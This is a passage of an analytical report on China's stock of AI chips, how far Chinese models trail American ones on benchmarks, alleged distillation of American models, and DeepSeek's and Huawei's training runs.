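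For the supply side, Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips. The total was about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has established what happened to the other 50,000.

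Epoch AI then assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of all diverted chips, though the share could be from 10 to 80 percent. If all the allegations were true, a share of one quarter would imply a total of about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is lower, at 530,000, because its model also allows for false allegations and chips that never reached China.

For the Chinese market, the model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, some with a few chips and some with thousands. Epoch AI assumed 20 to 200 sellers in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use a middleman. This produced a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI gave more weight to the lower, supply-side estimate, but the combined median was still 660,000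 because averaging two estimates with long upper tails pushes the median up.

The other well-known estimates are not independent of this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that number, and Epoch AI reused some of the CNAS assumptions about sellers. ChinaTalk's total is lower mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were powerful Blackwells. A single case can also change the result. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro charges became public.

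Customs records provide a partly separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of these chips may also be in the court cases, so the figure can't simply be added to the others.

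Nanos and colleagues report a much larger mismatch, with China's recorded server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The gap alone proves little, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are better evidence, because units arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, which would be about 620,000 H100e at the price in the Supermicro case.

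SemiAnalysis also estimates, partly from private data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to about 1.74 million H100e, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million. That is double Epoch AI's median, but it includes most of 2026. Adding the 620,000 H100e suggested by the 2026 trade figures to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives about 1.3 million, so the two estimates are compatible. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate, and outsiders can't check the private part.

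All these figures may be too low. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the amount of diversion.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk listed data centres abroad that Chinese companies use or are building with partners, estimated a range of possible sizes for each, and added a multiplier for unreported sites. A cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adds the most uncertainty. The list also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and data centres in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia.

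The result, about one million H100e, is sometimes useful as a rough guide to what the cloud industry supplies to China, but it is not an estimate for American cloud companies alone. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers how much of their capacity served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader rightly objected that this delay should not matter much. The chips in a training run need fast links to one another, but not to the engineers who started it, so a large cluster in Johor could train a model about as well as the same cluster in Shanghai. It is a bigger problem if the rented chips are scattered across many sites, and Chinese rules on sending data abroad may also get in the way.

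The United States can restrict this part of the stock more easily than chips already in China. In late 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company both owned and ran a large AI cluster abroad, so the chips mostly belong to companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. If the remote access rule of November 2026 ended all the rentals, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third.

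### Why China's share can be 5, 10 or 14 percent

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mostly because they include different chips. Adding up ChinaTalk's estimates in stages reproduces each figure fairly closely.

| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| The above and other Chinese designs | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
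| The above and smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| The above and chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14.2% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that the data show who owns chips, not who uses them. The figure is therefore useful for comparing Chinese companies with Google, which owned about 25 percent, but it understates how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

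Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent in the United States. Epoch AI worked this out from customs records, which is possible because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. The period runs into 2026, so the figure for China doesn't correspond exactly to the 9.1 percent in the table. The 10 percent figure is the best estimate of what China would have left if foreign companies stopped selling and renting chips to it.

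The 14 percent figure best describes what Chinese developers could use at the end of 2025. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise it to 15 percent.

China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, puts it at 18 percent by number of chips. If China has 18 percent of the chips but 10 percent of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data and puts China's share at 11 percent in gigawatts. The same data give about 5 percent in H100e, so Chinese-owned chips evidently use more than twice as much electricity as other chips for the same amount of computing.

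A comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit numbers, which is close to the 1.82 million in the table, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

The choice between these shares has a limited effect on China's expected lag. Five American companies own about 13 times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies together. The United States has received about 7 times as much as China since 2022, and the rest of the world has about 6 times as much as Chinese developers can use. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, these ratios imply lags of about 11, 9 and 8 months, respectively.

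China's share of the world's computing power may well have fallen since the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the amount of newly sold computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and China would have to match that growth to keep its share. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds the world's total computing power at the end of 2025. The United States received 78 percent of the new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何.

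### Estimating the stock from demand

ChinaTalk also approached the question from the opposite direction. The second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by a different author, estimates how many chips China needs for the work its AI systems do:

1. Running models for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses takes about 237,000 H100e around the clock.
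2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Training chips are available for about 2,336 hours each, so this needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. The total is about 558,000 H100e. The author assumes that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any time, and divides by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

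This is almost the same as the result from counting chips. The two counts are independent in that their authors worked separately, used mostly different data and compared results only afterwards. But the agreement is weak evidence that 2.8 million is right, because the second count depends heavily on the assumption of 20 percent. That count's author considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which gives a range of 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. At 15 percent, it would be 3.7 million.

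The method also appears to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include chips that are waiting for requests or idle between training runs, and the last step allows for idle chips again. Training uses about 34,000 H100e on average over a year. Adding the 237,000 for running models and dividing the sum by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

Several inputs are rough guesses too. The author estimates that government surveillance, military and industrial uses take 45,000 H100e, but has the least confidence in that number. Businesses that connect AI models to their own software account for another 50,000, assuming Chinese demand is 40 percent of American demand. About 300 million casual users who send a few short queries a day need only about 1,000 H100e.

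### How the chips are spread

No single developer can use all of China's chips. Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much each Chinese company owns, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
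| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

OpenAI used about as much computing power as there was in all of China, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used more than Chinese developers could access anywhere in the world. Even if one Chinese company controlled a fifth of ChinaTalk's total, it would have about 570,000 H100e, less than the smallest of the five American developers. A single developer's share may be much smaller than that, because China's chips also serve search engines, shops, video platforms and government agencies.

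The difference is even greater between individual sites. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling units in satellite images of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated from their number and size that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. They used Huawei's past sales to work out which chips were probably inside. About 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs appear to be running in three of the buildings, which together equal 81,000 H100e (range 36,000 to 141,000).

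After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about six months at Horinger and 13 days at Colossus 2.

Researchers may have missed some large Chinese clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats public data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. The Horinger data centre had used just 11 percent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. The rest could be in other large data centres or spread over many small ones that are of little use for training a frontier model.

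## Benchmark comparisons of Chinese and American models

American models have held the top score on Epoch AI's capability index since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. By other measures, Chinese developers are between a few weeks and eight months behind. Critics of the export controls tend to cite the short estimates and supporters the long ones, but the size of the lag alone can't show whether the controls work.

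### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which researchers score AI models. No single benchmark is useful for long, because the tests that challenged models in 2023 are far too easy for models in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many of them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the exams together. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

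score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability needed to score 50 percent) and s describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. Two models don't have to take the same tests, as long as enough other models connect them.

Chinese developers took 8.4 months to match the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 in Epoch AI's 2026 data. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.00. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.60. Z.ai, another Beijing developer, had come within 0.06 points of GPT-5 two weeks earlier.

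The lag can also run backwards from the Chinese model. Kimi K2.6 scores between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. Counting back to Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of 5.0 months, and counting back to GPT-5 gives 8.4. A compromise is to assume that American capability rose steadily between the two releases:

(151.60 − 150.00) ÷ (153.45 − 150.00) = 0.46

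Kimi K2.6 is 46 percent of the way from one to the other, which corresponds to late September 2025 and a lag of 6.8 months. The same releases can therefore produce a headline lag of five, seven or eight months.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on which date counts as a model's release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. The first Chinese model to beat o3's score, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026, nine months after the release and 13 months after the announcement.

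The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is higher than the score of every American model released before it. Comparisons between models are probably less uncertain than individual scores, because misjudging a benchmark tends to move several models' scores in the same direction. But an average over three years is much better evidence than a comparison of any one pair of models.

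### Whether the lag has shrunk

The time Chinese models take to catch up with American ones on Epoch AI's index has varied. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025, four months after Gemini's release. OpenAI's o3 stayed ahead of Chinese models for nine months, and its GPT-5 for eight.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office, tests Chinese models and combines the results in a similar way. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI then tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time, but still placed it behind the leading American models. According to Tabbit (2026), a site that summarises evaluations, CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2,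 which was six months older.

Moonshot announced a much larger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. The blogger scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 from the first results, which puts the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes the most consistent series of comparisons, but it covers only the cyberattack skills of open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well in three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs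 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

| Chinese model | Released | Tests | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | ECI | 5–8 months | Calculated above |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Five fields | About 6 months | Tabbit |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
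| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Preliminary ECI | 4–5 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | About 4 months | UK AISI |

Chinese models' lag behind American models probably shrank by two or three months between 2025 and the middle of 2026 and has changed little since. The evidence is thin, because the rows are based on different tests and Alibaba was already within four months of the American models in July 2025.

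Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. This widely quoted figure is weak evidence that the Chinese lag has fallen more sharply from its earlier average of seven months. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but the figure leaves out Chinese models with private weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. It also seems to depend on a lenient rule for when one model has caught up with another, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

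In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models. Such releases don't immediately change a lag measured back from the best Chinese model, because that lag is the time since American models first reached the Chinese level. Measuring a sudden American advance requires estimating how long Chinese models will take to match it. scaling01 did this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and projected that Chinese models would reach its estimated ECI score after 11 months, in March 2027. For cyberattacks, at least, that date looks too late, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the later Mythos 5 by October 2026.

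### Why the measures disagree

Kimi K3 did so well on some tests that people began to ask whether China had caught up with the United States, but its very poor results on others made the question seem absurd.

| Test | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot | Beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months behind |
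| Preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model |
| ExploitBench, attacks on browser software | 32%, against 76% for the leading American models |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 of 32 on average, against step 28.5 |

The first four rows come from scaling01. The last two come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the American average on ExploitBench, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

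Developers can prepare models for public tests by training them on similar tasks, and sometimes the test questions end up in the training data. Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of the benchmarks used tasks that weren't public.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
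|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public mathematics problems) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the public tests but is about 16 points behind on the private ones. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the estimated eight-month lag depends on CAISI's decision to give five fields equal weight. One of them is cybersecurity, where Chinese models do badly, and giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag. CAISI is also part of the US government, which restricts China's access to chips and wants confirmation that it is ahead.

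Z.ai made a similar claim of parity in August 2026, saying that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Two months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to reach that level in UK AISI's tests.

Easy tests also hide differences in capability. If s in the formula is 0.2, two models with capabilities of 150 and 155 score 50 and 73 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150. On one with a difficulty of 130, the same models score 98 and 99 percent. New benchmarks are usually hard, so they tend to show larger gaps than old ones.

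Preference votes can also make differences between models look smaller. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percent ahead of DeepSeek's in early 2026. Earlier editions took this comparison from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the leader has a rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is 40 points, and users prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing any of those preferences. Many users also ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes depend partly on style.

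Percentages from other sources are just as hard to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the American lead at 15 percent in early 2026, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who says Chinese models lag by two to three months. That is close to scaling01's trend estimate of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, which Chinese models are good at and which are useful at work. The index may therefore help a company choose a model but be a poor measure of the gap at the frontier.

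The differences between Chinese and American models are larger on long tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's short exercises but nearly seven months behind in a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

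All these tests cover models that outsiders can use, and American companies have stronger ones in-house. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to the true Chinese lag. Chinese developers may also delay releasing their models, but less is known about how long they wait.

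The Chinese models did better on price. UK AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, which can include a large profit or a loss, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing each model needs.

### Distillation

In its original form, distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the full range of probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next word. Companies do this with their own models all the time. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's text, which is enough for a cruder version:

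1. The developer writes a great many prompts in the areas where its own model is weak.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with as much of the reasoning as it can extract.
3. It discards the wrong or unhelpful answers.
4. It trains its own model on the rest.

The stronger model can also score the weaker model's answers. Either way, part of the computing happens on the chips that run the stronger model. Suppose a developer's model solves a problem once in 50 attempts. The developer must generate and check about 50 attempts to get one correct solution to train on. If a rival's model solves the problem nearly every time, the developer can pay for one or two answers instead. It still needs its own chips for the basic training, but it uses much less computing to find correct solutions.

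American complaints go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), an article about a White House warning that April.

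The government's most detailed accusation followed on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained through distillation.

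Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, in which case the list is poor evidence about the originals. The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, data from Fable 5 could have affected only the last stage of training.

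ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It mostly disputed whether the practice is wrong and said little about whether it took place.

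Several American companies, each with its own records, have described the same behaviour, so Chinese developers probably trained on the outputs of American models. How much they gained is much less certain. scaling01 looked for evidence of a gain in the Artificial Analysis scores and found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. But followers may improve faster because they know what works, and scaling01 does not think the test is a good one. Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, credits efficiency. He says that Chinese developers, short of chips, found ways to cut the computation needed for attention (the step in which a model relates each word to all the others) by a factor of ten.

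The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at cyberattacks. That would make sense if a distilled model learns only what appears in the other model's outputs. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against requests for cyberattacks, so a distiller would collect plenty of ordinary programming but few working attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better three months later, so any such handicap was temporary.

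Distillation can hide a developer's shortage of chips by keeping its models only slightly behind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by ABC News, argues that China can "never get ahead" by distilling. A developer that only copied could at best approach the models it copied, but it can also improve a distilled model through its own research and reinforcement learning.

### The missing baseline

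Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first American limits on AI chips took effect in October 2022, so it cannot show whether the controls changed the lag. Only recollections and informal estimates of the earlier lag are available. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and Zhang recalls a lag of two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. If these figures are right, the lag shrank greatly while the controls were in force. But it would probably have shrunk anyway, because ChatGPT had just shown Chinese companies what was possible and they invested heavily in copying it.

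Researchers could try to extend the series backwards, since companies such as Z.ai have released language models since 2021. But few Chinese models from that period were meant to compete with the best American models, and most would score close to zero on current benchmarks.

A fairly steady lag since 2023 is consistent with three explanations. The controls may hold China back, so that without them it would have drawn level by now. They may have no effect, because any follower stays a few months behind while it copies the leader. Or they may reduce China's supply of chips, but smuggling, rented chips and distillation make up for it. The formula given earlier predicts a lag of 8 to 11 months from China's share of computing power, but this does little to show which explanation is right, since China might have had fewer chips than the United States even without controls.

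Changes in the rules could separate these accounts, if nothing else important changed at the same time:

| Change | If the controls hold China back | If they do nothing | If leakage offsets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales tighten | Lag grows | No effect | Little effect |
| Limits on chip sales loosen and chips arrive | Lag shrinks | No effect | Little effect |
| Smuggling and renting become harder | Lag grows somewhat | No effect | Lag grows clearly |

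A crackdown on distillation would be a less useful test. If the lag grew afterwards, that would show Chinese developers had relied on American models, but they might have done so even with unlimited chips.

The record so far doesn't clearly fit any column. The time Chinese models took to catch up on Epoch AI's index rose from four months in July 2025 to eight or nine in early 2026. The chip limits of October 2023 could have caused that, as supplies of the H800 ran out and American clusters grew. But the lag then fell to about five months with Kimi K3, even though the H200 sales that the United States had approved were still stalled. American progress is also uneven, and a burst of releases lengthens the lag regardless of China's chip supply.

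Mistral, a French developer that faces no American chip limits, is a rough comparison for Chinese developers. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the index, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek's R1, released that January. Unrestricted access to chips is evidently not enough to keep up with the leading models. But Mistral has far less money than Alibaba, and Medium 3, unlike R1, is not a reasoning model, so the comparison can't show how Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

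Even a large effect would be hard to detect. With compute growing fivefold and algorithms improving threefold each year, a control that halved China's computing power would lengthen the lag by only about three months. The lag has varied by ten months since 2023, and only a few Chinese models a year set a new national record. The limits on rented chips from November 2026 are a better test than most because Chinese developers rent so much of their computing power. Any effect on published models is unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

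## What Chinese developers report about their chips and training runs

Chinese companies began describing the effects of the November 2026 rule within days, long before any effect could appear in benchmark scores. Their interests may bias these statements. A developer whose model is late would rather blame the US government than its own engineers, and reporting a shortage helps it ask for subsidies or a place in SMIC's queue. Companies using smuggled chips have good reason not to mention them, while companies selling Chinese chips want customers to believe the chips can train large models. Statements are more credible when they hurt the speaker's interests or when outsiders can check them.

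### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first American chip limits. In July 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek was still little known and he said he had no plans to raise funds, so he had less to gain from complaining than most. Liang also thought that part of Chinese developers' handicap was unrelated to chips. He put the compute the best of them needed at about four times what the best foreign developers needed for the same result, with one doubling due to less efficient model designs and training and the other to less efficient use of data.

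Five months later DeepSeek released V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time for each stage, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
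| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Readers can check the reported 2.66 million chip-hours without trusting the company. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported time, each chip would average about 340 trillion operations a second, or 17 percent of the H800's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An efficient team could manage that, so the reported chip time is believable.

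DeepSeek also reports that, because the H800's links were slow, it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage communication and sent each token to experts on at most four servers. The October 2022 limits therefore affected V3, but good engineers could largely work around them.

The $5.6 million is the rental value of the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek noted that it excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people who repeated the number left that out. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 processors would cost $61 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. That estimate relies on private sources, but a company with that many chips for research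 could still have done its final run for $5.6 million.

In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, at $294,000 for 147,000 H800-hours. This figure is also easy to misread, because it covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

American training costs were also lower than many people assumed. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the normal fall in costs. He was arguing for tighter controls on a competitor, but his figure suggests V3 was several times cheaper to train than a comparable American model.

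### From V3.2 to V4

In December 2025 DeepSeek admitted in its paper on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had received less training compute. The company planned to fix this with a larger initial training run. V3.2 was still built on a lightly extended version of the V3 base model, which was by then a year old. The admission may be partly an excuse, but the weakness was specific and users could see it for themselves.

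DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Its Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as V3. Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, which would be more than an eightfold increase over the 16 months between V3 and V4. DeepSeek's models therefore fell further behind the frontier in training compute. Either a shortage of chips or a preference for efficient methods could explain this.

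DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it used to train V4. Its technical report describes testing part of the software on both Nvidia and Huawei processors, which shows that the company was preparing the model for Huawei's chips. In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, which would have broken US export rules. The official published no evidence, and the administration had an interest in justifying stricter enforcement. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg broadcast, cites Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Sun as saying that DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some training as well as inference. "Some training" could mean anything from small experiments to a large part of V4's training.

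### Attempts to train on Chinese chips

DeepSeek had earlier tried to train R2, the successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend processors, with encouragement from Chinese officials, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run and went back to Nvidia chips for training, keeping the Ascends for inference. People familiar with the project blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and software weaker than Nvidia's. These problems matter more in training than in inference, where a failed server loses only its own users' requests.

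Huawei has nevertheless trained large models on its own hardware. Its paper *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Because this model uses all its parameters for every token, the run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4 Pro's run a year later. A month after that paper, Huawei described a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on 6,000 Ascends at 30 percent of their theoretical speed. Huawei makes the chips and could assign its best engineers to every fault, so its success is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would fare.

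| Developer | Model | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters, April 2025 | 8,192 Ascends | Completed |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters, May 2025 | 6,000 Ascends | Completed |
| DeepSeek | R2, 2025 | Ascends, number unknown | Moved back to Nvidia |
| Z.ai | GLM-Image, 16 billion parameters, January 2026 | Ascends, number unknown | Completed |
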